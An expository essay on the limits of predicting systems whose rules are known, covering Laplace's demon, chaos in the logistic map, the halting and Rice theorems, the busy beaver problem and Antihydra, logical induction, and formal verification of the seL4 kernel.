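# Does knowing a system's algorithm let you predict its behaviour? Programs, chips, evolved circuits, brains and trained networks

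## What it means to know an algorithm and to predict behaviour

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions for turning an input into an output. A computer program is an algorithm in this strict sense. Scientists also use the word more loosely, for the rule by which a circuit of nerve cells or a trained neural network turns signals into behaviour. A trained neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that an optimisation procedure has adjusted. Knowing the rule is sometimes enough to predict what a system will do, as when a person who can add predicts what a pocket calculator will display. But people have written programs of a few lines whose behaviour they cannot predict, and dog owners predict their dogs quite well without knowing how a brain works. How much knowing a mechanism helps an observer predict behaviour depends on which parts of it she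 knows and what sort of prediction she wants.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the classic statement of the optimistic view in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant, and that could also carry out the calculations. He wrote that "nothing would be uncertain" for such an intelligence, and that it would know the future as well as the past. He had astronomy in mind, and counted the return of Halley's comet as a confirmation of the method. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the comet and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.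 But he expected the human mind always to remain "infinitely removed" from the intelligence he described.

On this view, probability depends partly on what an observer knows and partly on what she does not. In Laplace's example, one of three urns is full of black balls and the other two are full of white balls. Someone who knows only this should assign a probability of one third to drawing a black ball from the third urn. The urns' contents stay the same, but if she learns that the first urn holds white balls, the probability rises to one half. If she then learns the same about the second, black becomes certain.

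Later writers call Laplace's intelligence a demon. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) splits its powers into three: the demon knows the true rule by which the world changes, it knows the exact starting state, and it can compute as fast as it likes. Laplace's claim also rests on determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Determinism alone does not make anything predictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* points out that no intelligence within a world like ours could have the computing power to predict that world's future, and that parts of a world without determinism could still be highly predictable.

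### The parts of a mechanism and the levels of description

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a machine simple enough to show what it means to know a mechanism. A wheel clicks round by a third of a turn every second, from position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1, unless someone outside holds it still with a lever. A lamp is on in position 3 and off in the others. These rules fit in a small table.

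To predict whether the lamp will be on a second from now, a person who has memorised this table also needs to know the state, which is the wheel's present position, and the coming input, which is what somebody is about to do with the lever. If the lamp is off and the lever stays off, the wheel is in position 1 or 2. If she has no reason to favour either, the lamp has an even chance of coming on at the next click. She can then work out the state, because the lamp comes on if the wheel was in position 2 and stays off if it was in position 1. After that, she can predict the lamp at every click as long as she knows what will be done with the lever.

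Parameters are quantities that stay fixed while the system runs. In the wheel they are trivial (a third of a turn, one second). In a brain they include the strengths of the synapses, the contacts through which neurons influence one another, and in an artificial neural network they are the weights of its connections. You can predict almost nothing from a rule such as "each unit adds up its weighted inputs" until you know the weights. Prediction also depends on the condition of the physical device, since the table describes a wheel in working order and a worn cog may slip. Turing said that, strictly speaking, machines with sharply separate states do not exist, because everything moves continuously, but it is convenient to treat some machines as if they had such states.

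Real computers differ from the wheel mostly in how many states they have. Turing estimated that the computer then running in Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000. No one could write out a table of what the machine does in each state. Programmers instead work with a short description that determines the machine's steps.

An observer may also know the same machine at different levels of description. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three in his 1982 book on vision and used a supermarket cash register to explain them. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because shoppers expect the bill to follow certain rules: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not affect the bill, paying for two piles separately costs the same as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these rules define addition.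 The middle level is the representation and the algorithm, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolbook method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the hardware, which may be wires and transistors, or a child with a pencil who follows the same method.

A customer who knows only the top level can predict the bill for any basket, but not how long the machine will take to calculate it or what will happen if somebody spills coffee on the keys. Marr held that the levels are only loosely coupled, so each phenomenon has to be explained at the right one. The afterimage a person sees after staring at a light bulb is related to the physical machinery of vision. An explanation of why a drawing of a wire cube seems to flip between two orientations must also mention the two solid shapes that the drawing fits equally well.

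Marr's levels describe the device, whereas the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, classified the strategies a person can use to predict it, which he called stances. From the physical stance, she reasons from the thing's actual physical state and the laws of nature, and predicts, for example, that a branch will break when the snow comes. From the design stance, she assumes that each part will do its job, so she can predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing what the bell consists of. From the intentional stance, she ascribes beliefs and desires to the system and works out what would be reasonable for it to do. She can predict, for example, that a mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go toward the cheese.

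Design-stance predictions fail when something breaks. Only the physical stance can foresee the breakage, and for a complicated machine that usually takes far more calculation than anyone could manage. Intentional predictions further assume that the system is well designed for its goals, so a lapse or a flaw will also make them fail. Dennett justified this assumption for animals by appealing to natural selection, which tends to leave creatures that respond suitably to common events in their surroundings. Someone who predicts the mouse's behaviour this way therefore relies on a fact about how mice evolved and on no facts about how their brains are wired.

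### Five kinds of prediction and a way to score them

Predictions differ in strength. The strongest kind gives the exact next output, for example that the lamp will be on one second from now. A weaker kind gives a probability for that output, such as the one half that the observer of the wheel began with. Another kind gives a long-run frequency over many outputs. With the lever off, anyone who has the table can predict that the lamp will be on for one second in every three, even without knowing the state.

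A guarantee states that something will never happen. Marr mentions a more or less standard algorithm for noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) that cannot lose. W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built a machine that runs it out of Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. An opponent who has never seen the machine move can be sure that she will not beat it. Finally, one can predict an end result without predicting the steps that lead to it. The mouse will end up at the cheese, though no one can trace its path in advance.

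A system may allow one of these but not another. The Lorenz system, a set of equations that began as a model of atmospheric convection, is an example. A researcher whom The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, asked about controlling the brain said he could not predict exactly where the system's state would be far in the future, but he could guarantee that, with its parameters held constant, the state would always lie within a tiny fraction of the available space.

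Probabilistic forecasts also need their own test, because a single outcome can't show that a forecast of 70 per cent was right or wrong. A forecaster is calibrated when events to which she gives probability p happen in a fraction p of cases. Statisticians also use "calibration" to mean fitting a model's unknown parameters to data, as in Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001). Calibration alone is a weak test of a forecaster. For example, if it rains on five days out of ten, Anna might forecast a 50 per cent chance of rain every day, while Ben forecasts 80 per cent on five days, four of them wet, and 20 per cent on the other five, one of them wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are more useful.

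The logarithmic score separates them. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and everyone else scores below that. With logarithms to base 2, Anna scores log₂ 0.5, which is −1. Ben gave 0.8 to the actual outcome on eight days and 0.2 on two, so he scores (8 × log₂ 0.8 + 2 × log₂ 0.2) / 10, or about −0.72. If Clara shares Ben's hunches but states them as 99 per cent and 1 per cent, she scores about −1.34, which is worse than Anna. Anyone who gives probability zero to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Forecasters can expect to score best by stating the probability they really hold, which is why people who compare forecasts use this score.

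### What can stay uncertain when the rule is known

An observer who has the right rule may still face uncertainty from six sources.

1. Unknown inputs. Nobody who owns the table for Turing's wheel can tell from it when a passer-by will press the lever.
2. Unmeasured state or parameters. Often the observer has to estimate the missing values. UQ4Covid's *Uncertainty quantification (UQ) glossary* includes a warning about the next step, in which a modeller plugs in the estimates and then treats the result as if they were the true values.
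3. Growth of small errors. In some systems a tiny error about the starting state grows until it swamps the forecast. This is sensitive dependence on initial conditions, the main mark of a chaotic system, and it is why weather forecasts are much better for the next few days than for the next few weeks. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an ideal billiard table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. Two shots along almost the same line stay close while they bounce off the straight cushions, but bounces off the curved obstacle drive them apart.
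4. Physical randomness. Many physicists take quantum events to have no cause that settles their outcome, although a deterministic version of quantum theory, named after David Bohm, keeps the question open. Dennett argued that in a digital computer such effects would cancel out, unless someone built in an amplifier for them, such as a randomiser that runs on radium.
5. Computation not yet done, where the facts in hand already settle the answer but nobody has worked it out.
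6. The system's reaction to the prediction, as when a person hears a forecast of her own choice and does the opposite.

Better instruments and fuller records reduce uncertainty about inputs, states and parameters. They help much less with errors that grow during the forecast, because each further step multiplies the precision needed. If some events are truly random, no measurement will make them predictable.

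It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a system's behaviour is random or follows a fixed rule. Turing imagined one computer that makes certain choices by throwing a die and another that takes them from the digits of π. Someone who only watches the two machines cannot normally tell them apart, but anyone who has the π program can predict every choice the second machine will make with it. Similarly, in physics, a chaotic system that follows strict laws can produce a record that looks random.

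Turing thought that Laplace's universe differed from a computer mainly in how small errors grow. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre, he wrote, could decide whether a man is killed by an avalanche a year later. In a machine with well-separated states, he argued, fairly accurate knowledge of the state at one moment gives fairly accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. He was right about small disturbances to the hardware, which leave each switch on or off as before. But a small mistake about the numbers in the machine's memory can grow, even in a one-line program.

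### The map x → 4x(1−x)

Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it by 4x(1−x), and repeat. From 0.3 the rule leads to 0.84, then to 0.5376, and so on. Mathematicians call it the logistic map, and ecologists use maps of this kind as simple models of a population that breeds fast and runs short of room. The rule has no inputs and no random element, and anybody with a calculator can carry it out. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by one millionth:

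| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

For ten steps, either run would be a good forecast of the other, but at step 20 one is near the top of the interval and the other is near the bottom.

The gap grows because of the slope of the map. One application multiplies a small gap by the size of the slope at that point, which is |4 − 8x|. This is close to 4 near the ends of the interval and close to 0 near the middle, so gaps sometimes shrink. Over many steps, growth depends on the average logarithm of the slope's size along the run, called the Lyapunov exponent. Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that for this map it equals log 2 for typical starting values. The gap therefore doubles at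 every step on average, and twenty doublings turn a millionth into roughly one, the width of the whole interval. Knill's example starts with an error of 10⁻¹⁶, which reaches the same size at step 53. Ten more decimal places of precision, which would be unrealistic for any real measurement, therefore extend the prediction by 33 steps.

A formula for the answer does not help. This map happens to have one, which Weisstein gives in *Logistic Map--r=4* as xₙ = ½{1 − cos[2ⁿ arccos(1 − 2x₀)]}. It gives the value at step 20, or step 1,000, without calculating the steps between. But the factor 2ⁿ multiplies any error in the observer's value for x₀, so the formula only reaches a wrong number with less calculation. An observer can reproduce the run perfectly by copying the starting value to the last digit in the computer's memory and repeating the same arithmetic, but not by measuring that value.

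Long-run frequencies are a different story. Weisstein derives them by a change of variable. Write x as sin²(πy/2), with y also between 0 and 1. In terms of y the rule becomes very simple: double y if it is at most one half, and otherwise replace it by 2 − 2y. This stretches each half of the interval over the whole of it, so an even spread of values stays even from one step to the next. Translated back into x, the even spread becomes the density

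ρ(x) = 1 / (π√(x(1−x))),

which is lowest in the middle and climbs steeply towards 0 and 1. To find how often x exceeds 0.9, take the share of the y interval that corresponds to it, 1 − (2/π) arcsin √0.9. The result is about 0.205. An even spread of x itself would have given 0.1.

Almost every starting value leads to this frequency, with exceptions such as 0.75, which the rule maps to itself. Apart from these exceptions, an observer who knows the rule but not the starting value can predict that x will exceed 0.9 about 2,050 times in 10,000 steps. If she uses the exact long-run frequency, about 0.205, as her probability of "above 0.9" at every step, she is calibrated in the long run, with a logarithmic score of about −0.73. This is better than the −1 she would get by always giving a probability of 0.5, but her forecasts of individual steps are still poor compared with those of someone who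 knows the exact state and scores 0.

Frigg and colleagues describe an apprentice of Laplace's demon who knows the true rule but can measure the starting state only approximately. She applies the rule to many possible starting states and takes the share that lands in each part of the interval as its probability. Between the first few steps and the long run, these probabilities can predict better than the long-run frequencies. They remain as informative as her first measurement allows, even after the possible states have spread out.

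All of this assumes that the rule is right. A second apprentice in the same paper has a rule that is slightly wrong. In Frigg and colleagues' example, a fish population follows a modified map while this apprentice uses 4x(1−x), and the two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step. They ran 1,024 starting points close to a true value under both rules and sorted the results into 32 bins. After two and four steps the two distributions overlapped fairly well. After eight they had almost nothing in common, and the apprentice was assigning high probability to events that did not happen. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a small error in a nonlinear rule harms a forecast more than a small error about the state, because a forecaster can use probabilities to allow for uncertainty about the state but has no comparable remedy for a wrong rule. Other philosophers have responded with theorems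 of their own and argue that the evidence does not support so general a conclusion, which would undermine much of climate science if true. Their dispute is over how many other systems behave like the fish population, and it does not affect the calculation for the fish.

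## Short programs that can be read in full

Someone who reads a short computer program can know both its rule and its starting state exactly, whereas a forecaster of fish populations can be wrong about either. The source code is the complete rule, the reader can copy the state to the last digit, and the program does the same thing every time it runs on the same input. Yet programs surprise even the people who write them, and Turing discussed two reasons for this in his 1950 paper.

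Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not calculated what to expect or had calculated in a hurry. He was answering the objection that a machine can never take us by surprise, which he traced to a fallacy he thought especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. They assume that when a mind meets a fact, "all consequences of that fact spring into the mind simultaneously with it", but in reality somebody has to work the consequences out.

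The other reason concerns people who can only watch a program run. Turing argued that failing to find laws of human behaviour would not prove that there are none, and he offered as evidence a small program he had written for the Manchester computer. It used 1000 units of storage, and when given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. At two seconds each, trying all 10¹⁶ numbers would take more than 600 million years. In the thousand years that Turing allowed, an observer could try fewer than two in a million. He did not prove that a cleverer observer would also fail. Modern cryptographers similarly assume that nobody can predict a good cipher's output without the key, based on years of failed attacks rather than a proof.

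Turing's challenge only works on someone who lacks the source code. With the code, she could work out any of the program's replies by following the instructions on paper or loading them into another computer. This is execution, which means finding out what a system does by carrying out its steps, on the system or on a copy. The fallacy about consequences concerns a person who already has the code. She has a method that is sure to reach the reply, but she does not know the reply until she has done the work. She would like a shortcut, a way to predict the reply with less computation than execution takes.

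### Why no program can predict every program

Perhaps the simplest question about a program is whether it will ever stop. A program that counts to a hundred stops, and one that repeats the same instruction forever does not. No program can answer this question correctly for every program and input, a result known as the halting theorem.

1. Suppose somebody has written such a program, H. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H always finishes. It prints "halts" if p stops on x, and "runs forever" if it does not.
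2. The text of a program is a string of symbols, so it can itself serve as an input. In particular, H can handle the case in which p receives its own text.
3. Write a new program, D, that contains H. Given the text of a program p, D uses H to find out whether p halts on its own text. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H prints "halts" for this case, D loops forever. If H prints "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so there can be no such H.

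Turing had published a result of this kind in 1936, and in the 1950 paper he answered people who thought it proved human minds superior to machines. He agreed that whenever a particular machine gives a definite answer to the critical question about itself, we know that the answer is wrong. But this shows only that we can do better than that one machine on that question, and another machine might answer it correctly. Replacing H with a real program that sometimes fails to answer shows how. If the program never answers the question about D, then D waits for it forever, and anyone who understands how D works can say that D never stops.

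The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953. Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. An example is "prints 7 for at least one input". The theorem states that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. For the proof, suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property, and let g be a program that has it. (In the opposite case, use the negation of the property.) For any program p and input x, write a program q that runs p on x, ignores the result, and then does whatever g does. If p halts on x, q behaves like g and has the property. If p never halts, q never outputs anything and lacks it. A program that could decide the property in every case would therefore solve the halting problem. Rice's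 theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "print", or about a limited run, such as whether it stops within a thousand steps.

Strictly speaking, these theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so if it runs long enough without input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. An observer could find out whether it stops by waiting for as many steps as there are states, but even for Turing's Manchester computer that would take far too long to be practical.

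Many programs are certain to stop, and the observer then only wants the result sooner than the machine will produce it. The computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that no shortcut works for all of these programs either. Their proof of this result, the time hierarchy theorem, adds a time limit to the same trick. Suppose a program S can tell, for any program, whether it will print "yes" within t steps, and suppose S needs only about √t steps to do so. We can then write a program D that takes a program text of n characters, sets t to 2ⁿ, uses S to find out whether that program would print "yes" within t steps when given its own text, and prints the opposite. D needs about √t steps for S and a little more for the rest. The total is less than t if D's text is long enough, and we can always lengthen the text with blank lines. When D is run on its own text, it prints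 "no" if S predicts "yes", and prints "yes" within the limit if S predicts anything else, so S is wrong about D in both cases.

In its usual form, the time hierarchy theorem states that computers can solve strictly more problems when given more time. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n³ steps on inputs of length n, but not in about n². The theorem concerns steps rather than seconds, so a faster computer running the same program will still finish first. It also doesn't rule out shortcuts for particular programs. A program that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time performs about a million additions, but the formula n(n+1)/2 gives the total, 500,000,500,000, with one addition, one multiplication and one halving.

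### The busy beaver problem

How small can a program be before its readers get stuck? The mathematician Tibor Radó invented a game in 1962 that makes this question precise. It uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers that move along an endless tape of cells, reading and writing a 0 or a 1 in one cell at a time. A machine has a small number of states. For each state and each symbol, a table gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Every machine starts on a tape full of zeros, and it halts if it reaches an entry that the table leaves blank. The busy beaver number S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting. Here is the complete table of the five-state machine that runs longest:

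| State | If the cell holds 0 | If the cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to C |
| B | write 1, move right, go to C | write 1, move right, go to B |
| C | write 1, move right, go to D | write 0, move left, go to E |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move left, go to D |
| E | halt | write 0, move left, go to A |

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found this machine in 1989. It halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run easily. It was much harder to show that no other five-state machine halts later. Anyone who knew S(5) could tell whether a five-state machine halts by running it for that many steps, since a machine that was still going would never stop. A program that could compute S(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, and no program can do that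 either. Individual values can still be proved, and by 1983 mathematicians had shown that the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Allen Brady, who proved the fourth, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online group, most of whom had no academic post, proved him wrong. There are about 16.7 trillion possible five-state tables. The group cut these to 181,385,789 by filling in a table's entries only when the machine reached them, and by skipping any machine that differed from another only in the names of its states. They then ran each machine through a series of programs called deciders, each of which returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown".

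Nearly all their deciders for non-halting machines work in the same way. A machine's configuration is its state, its position and the contents of the tape. A decider looks for a set of configurations that contains the starting configuration, contains none in which the machine halts, and is such that a step from any configuration in the set always leads to another in the set. A short calculation can be enough to find such a set, which proves that the machine never halts, because the machine can never leave the set. The set may contain many configurations that the machine never visits, which often makes it easier to describe than the machine's real path.

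No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed a separate proof. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. In spring 2024, a contributor known as mxdys released a proof of the whole result, verified by the proof assistant Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on this research, Marcelo Fornet began translating the proof into Lean, another proof assistant, with the help of the language model Claude. The translation was complete in July 2026.

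The winning machine also has a shortcut. Ben Brubaker, in *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, recounts that the mathematician Pascal Michel proved in 1993 that the machine's table amounts to a simple rule about numbers. The rule starts with x = 0 and depends on the remainder when x is divided by 3. If the remainder is 0, x becomes (5x + 18)/3. If it is 1, x becomes (5x + 22)/3. If it is 2, the machine halts. The numbers run 0, 6, 16, 34, 64, 114, up to the fifteenth, 12,284, which leaves remainder 2. Fifteen divisions therefore show that the machine halts, and formulas for the length of each stage give the exact number of steps. Nobody designed the machine to follow a simple rule. Some researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" with no description simpler than their tables, but Brubaker reports that the most notable five- and six-state machines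 studied so far all have fairly simple descriptions. This may be partly because researchers find it easier to study machines they can describe.

In June 2024 the group found a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, and nobody has been able to prove whether it ever stops, even though its table amounts to a simple rule. The rule starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. At each step, it adds 2 to the counter if the number is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then adds half the number, rounded down, to the number itself. It stops if the counter reaches −1. The numbers begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, and after each of these the counter stands at 2, 4, 6, 5, 7, 9, 11, 10. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* gives a version in eight lines of Python.

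If even and odd numbers turned up like heads and tails, the counter would rise by half a unit per step on average, and its chance of ever getting back down to −1 would be easy to work out. Let P(n) be that chance when the counter stands at n. The next step leads to n − 1 or n + 2 with equal probability, so

P(n) = ½P(n − 1) + ½P(n + 2).

Substituting P(n) = rⁿ gives r³ − 2r + 1 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. Since P(−1) must equal 1, P(n) = rⁿ⁺¹. Contributors have followed the rule for 2³⁸ steps (about 275 billion), and the counter had passed 2³⁷ by then. Under the coin-flip model, the chance that Antihydra ever halts from there is less than one in 10 to the power 28 billion.

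The mathematician John Conway coined the word "probviously" for conclusions of this sort. They are not proofs, because they treat the numbers as random when a fixed rule produces them. Blanchard and colleagues mention that a bad probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt even when there is already a proof that it does not. Running Antihydra for longer will settle the question only if it halts, because no finite run can prove that it goes on forever.

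The difficulty resembles that of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem from 1937. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. In both problems, mathematicians have few tools for proving anything about the long-run mix of odd and even numbers in the sequence. Brubaker explains that solving one would not automatically solve the other and that no one knows of an exact link between them, although Antihydra is often said to encode the conjecture. Antihydra also involves only one starting number, not all of them.

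The number of undecided six-state machines on the lists that contributors post to BusyBeaverWiki fell from 1,618 on 20 October 2025 to 608 on 30 October 2026. No one has independently checked these lists, and they count several machines as one if deciding one would settle the others. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives 1,303 for the later date when each machine is counted separately. In August 2026 mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 machines, and others had confirmed two of them when that month's bulletin came out. The bulletin for September attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

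Antihydra is still on the list, along with about twenty other machines or families of machines of the same kind. By coin-flip arguments, nine of these almost certainly run forever, most of the others almost certainly halt, and one has an estimated 2 in 5 chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), though they add that they are keeping up a tradition of such predictions. S(6) is known to be enormous. The record-holding machine takes more steps than a tower of powers of 2 (2 to the power 2 to the power 2, and so on) whose height is itself a tower of 65,536 twos. No physical computer could run it to the end, but the person who found it proved, by reasoning about its rule, that it halts.

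### Irreducible computation and coarse descriptions

The time hierarchy theorem shows that some computations have no shortcut. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), Stephen Wolfram made the much broader claim that such computations, which he called computationally irreducible, are common. He wrote that one can always find out what a program will do by running it, but that when its behaviour is complex, answering a question about it may take an amount of work that nobody can reduce. He added that this does not mean the program is a bad model.

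Much of Wolfram's evidence came from cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight colour patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, such rules, which Wolfram numbered from 0 to 255. Some quickly settle into stripes or a blank row. Others produce patterns with no visible order, even when they start from a single black cell with no random input. Wolfram suspected that human behaviour appears free for the same reason, and that trains of thought follow definite rules whose results nobody can reach faster than by working through them. His wider claim is an inference from many examples, and failing to find a shortcut is much weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

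The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied in 2004, in *Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems*, that an observer seldom wants to know the colour of every cell. They grouped cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour according to a fixed recipe, and looked for a simple rule that would determine the blocks' later colours from their current colours alone. Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. It turns a cell black if the cell and both its neighbours are black, or if one of the neighbours is the only black cell of the three. From a random start, it produces an irregular pattern of triangles.

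We can divide the row into blocks of three cells, call a block black only if all three of its cells are black, and look at the blocks after every third step. The colours of three neighbouring cells depend on five cells one step earlier, and of the 32 ways to colour those five, only all black produces three black cells. Tracing back three steps in the same way shows that a block is black exactly when all nine cells in it and its two neighbouring blocks were black three steps earlier. So the blocks follow a simple rule, in which a block stays black if it and both its neighbours are black, and otherwise becomes or remains white. Every run of black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps, and we can predict without running the automaton that a run of 100 black blocks will be gone after 150 steps.

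Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions of this sort for 240 of the 256 rules. The 240 include rule 110, which can perform any computation a Turing machine can, so by the halting theorem no general method can answer some questions about its long-run behaviour. Its coarse description is still predictable because it leaves out the details those questions depend on.

How much a coarse picture helps depends on what the observer wants to know. With rule 146, the coarse picture soon becomes entirely white, while the cells go on changing in ways it does not show. It is therefore of very little use to someone who needs the colour of one particular cell at step 10,000. An automaton can be irreducible and still allow coarse prediction, because the lack of a shortcut to its exact state does not rule out shortcuts to other facts about it.

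### Probabilities for facts that logic already settles

The coin-flip estimate for Antihydra is a probability for something that is not random. Eight lines of code determine whether Antihydra halts, just as the definition of π determines every digit of π. No one has come close to computing the digit in decimal place 10³⁰. A reader who knows a correct program for π has all the information that determines this digit, but without computing it she can sensibly give only a probability of one tenth that it is a 7. Uncertainty that comes only from computation not yet done is called logical uncertainty.

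Ordinary probability theory does not allow her to give "the digit is 7" a probability of one tenth. It requires probability 1 for anything that follows logically from what one is certain of, so she must give the statement probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This rule assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it, which Turing called a fallacy.

One tenth is still a reasonable forecast. If she makes it for many uncomputed digits and someone later works them out, she can expect to be calibrated. Mathematicians have long conjectured that every digit has a long-run frequency of one tenth in π, and the trillions of known digits fit this. If she gives all ten digits equal probability, her logarithmic score is log₂ 0.1, or about −3.32 per digit, while someone who runs the program scores 0 only because they have done the computation and she has not.

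It is less clear what makes one set of such probabilities better than another when the problems differ and nobody knows the right frequencies. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed an answer in *Logical Induction* (2016). They imagine a market that sets a daily price between 0 and 1 dollar on mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence is worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability. A separate process slowly proves theorems, one at a time. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on the prices. Each program's daily running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

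A trader exploits the market if its possible gains are unlimited while its possible losses stay within a fixed limit. The possible gains and losses are those given by every valuation of its shares that is logically compatible, in a basic sense, with the theorems proved so far. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader of this kind can exploit the market. For example, if the market set a price of 0.2 on "the digit in place 10ⁿ is 7" for every n, a trader could sell one such share after another, collecting 20 cents each time and paying out a dollar about one time in ten. As long as it waited for old bets to settle before making new ones, it would earn about 10 cents a share indefinitely.

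Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can satisfy the criterion. Their algorithm gives a budget to every possible trader and then sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined orders cannot make a profit. Several results follow for any market that meets the criterion:

- Each price settles down in the long run, and the final prices obey the laws of probability.
- If a fast program can list a series of theorems, their prices come close to 1 by the day each appears on the list, even if the proofs take vastly longer to find.
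- If no fast trader can find a pattern in a series of digits, the prices approach the true frequencies. For the series of 7s in π, that would be one tenth.
- If the theorem-proving process can neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1. This could turn out to be the case for "Antihydra never halts".

These results concern what happens eventually, and they put no useful limit on how long the prices may stay bad. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Logical induction gives a precise sense in which a reasoner with limited time can hold good probabilities about a program she can read, but it does not replace the computation, because the price for an unpatterned digit stays near one tenth until someone works the digit out.

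### Programs that people can prove things about

The halting theorem shows that no single method can determine, for every program, whether it halts. It doesn't follow that no one can know what a particular complex program will do. Any one program either halts or runs forever, so the right answer for it is given by one of two trivial programs, one that always prints "halts" and one that always prints "runs forever". The theorem doesn't establish how hard it is to find out which one is right in a given case.

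Some short programs are very hard to predict. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is false. To predict with certainty whether it halts, a person would have to settle the conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Another machine, with 748 states, searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. Gödel proved that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. So if set theory is consistent, the machine runs forever, but no proof within set theory can establish this. BusyBeaverWiki also reports claims from September 2026 of a 256-state machine with the same property, for which a formal check was still in progress. Most mathematicians would still confidently predict that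 the set theory machines never halt, because they trust set theory.

One practical way around the theorems is to let a method return "unknown". The busy beaver deciders do this, and together with thirteen special proofs they settled every five-state machine. Similarly, Linux checks a certain kind of small add-on program before running it and refuses any that it cannot show to be safe, so it also rejects some harmless ones. Another way is to restrict the language, as Coq does by allowing only functions that are certain to finish.

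The most ambitious approach is to write a program and a proof about it together. Gerwin Klein and colleagues did this in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009). A kernel is the central part of an operating system. It controls memory and what other programs may do, so a mistake in it can put the whole computer at risk. The team wrote a specification of what each request to the kernel should do, then used a proof assistant to prove that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code can do only what the specification allows. It follows that no request will make the kernel run forever, and that the kernel will never read through an empty pointer, a common cause of crashes.

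Klein and colleagues designed the kernel to make the proof easier. They kept interrupts switched off for most of the kernel's running time, which left far fewer possible orders of events to consider. They also avoided features of C that are hard to reason about, such as pointers to temporary variables. Even so, the proof and its tools took about 20 person-years, and the work on the C code uncovered 144 defects. People who want guarantees about a trained neural network cannot redesign it this way without retraining it.

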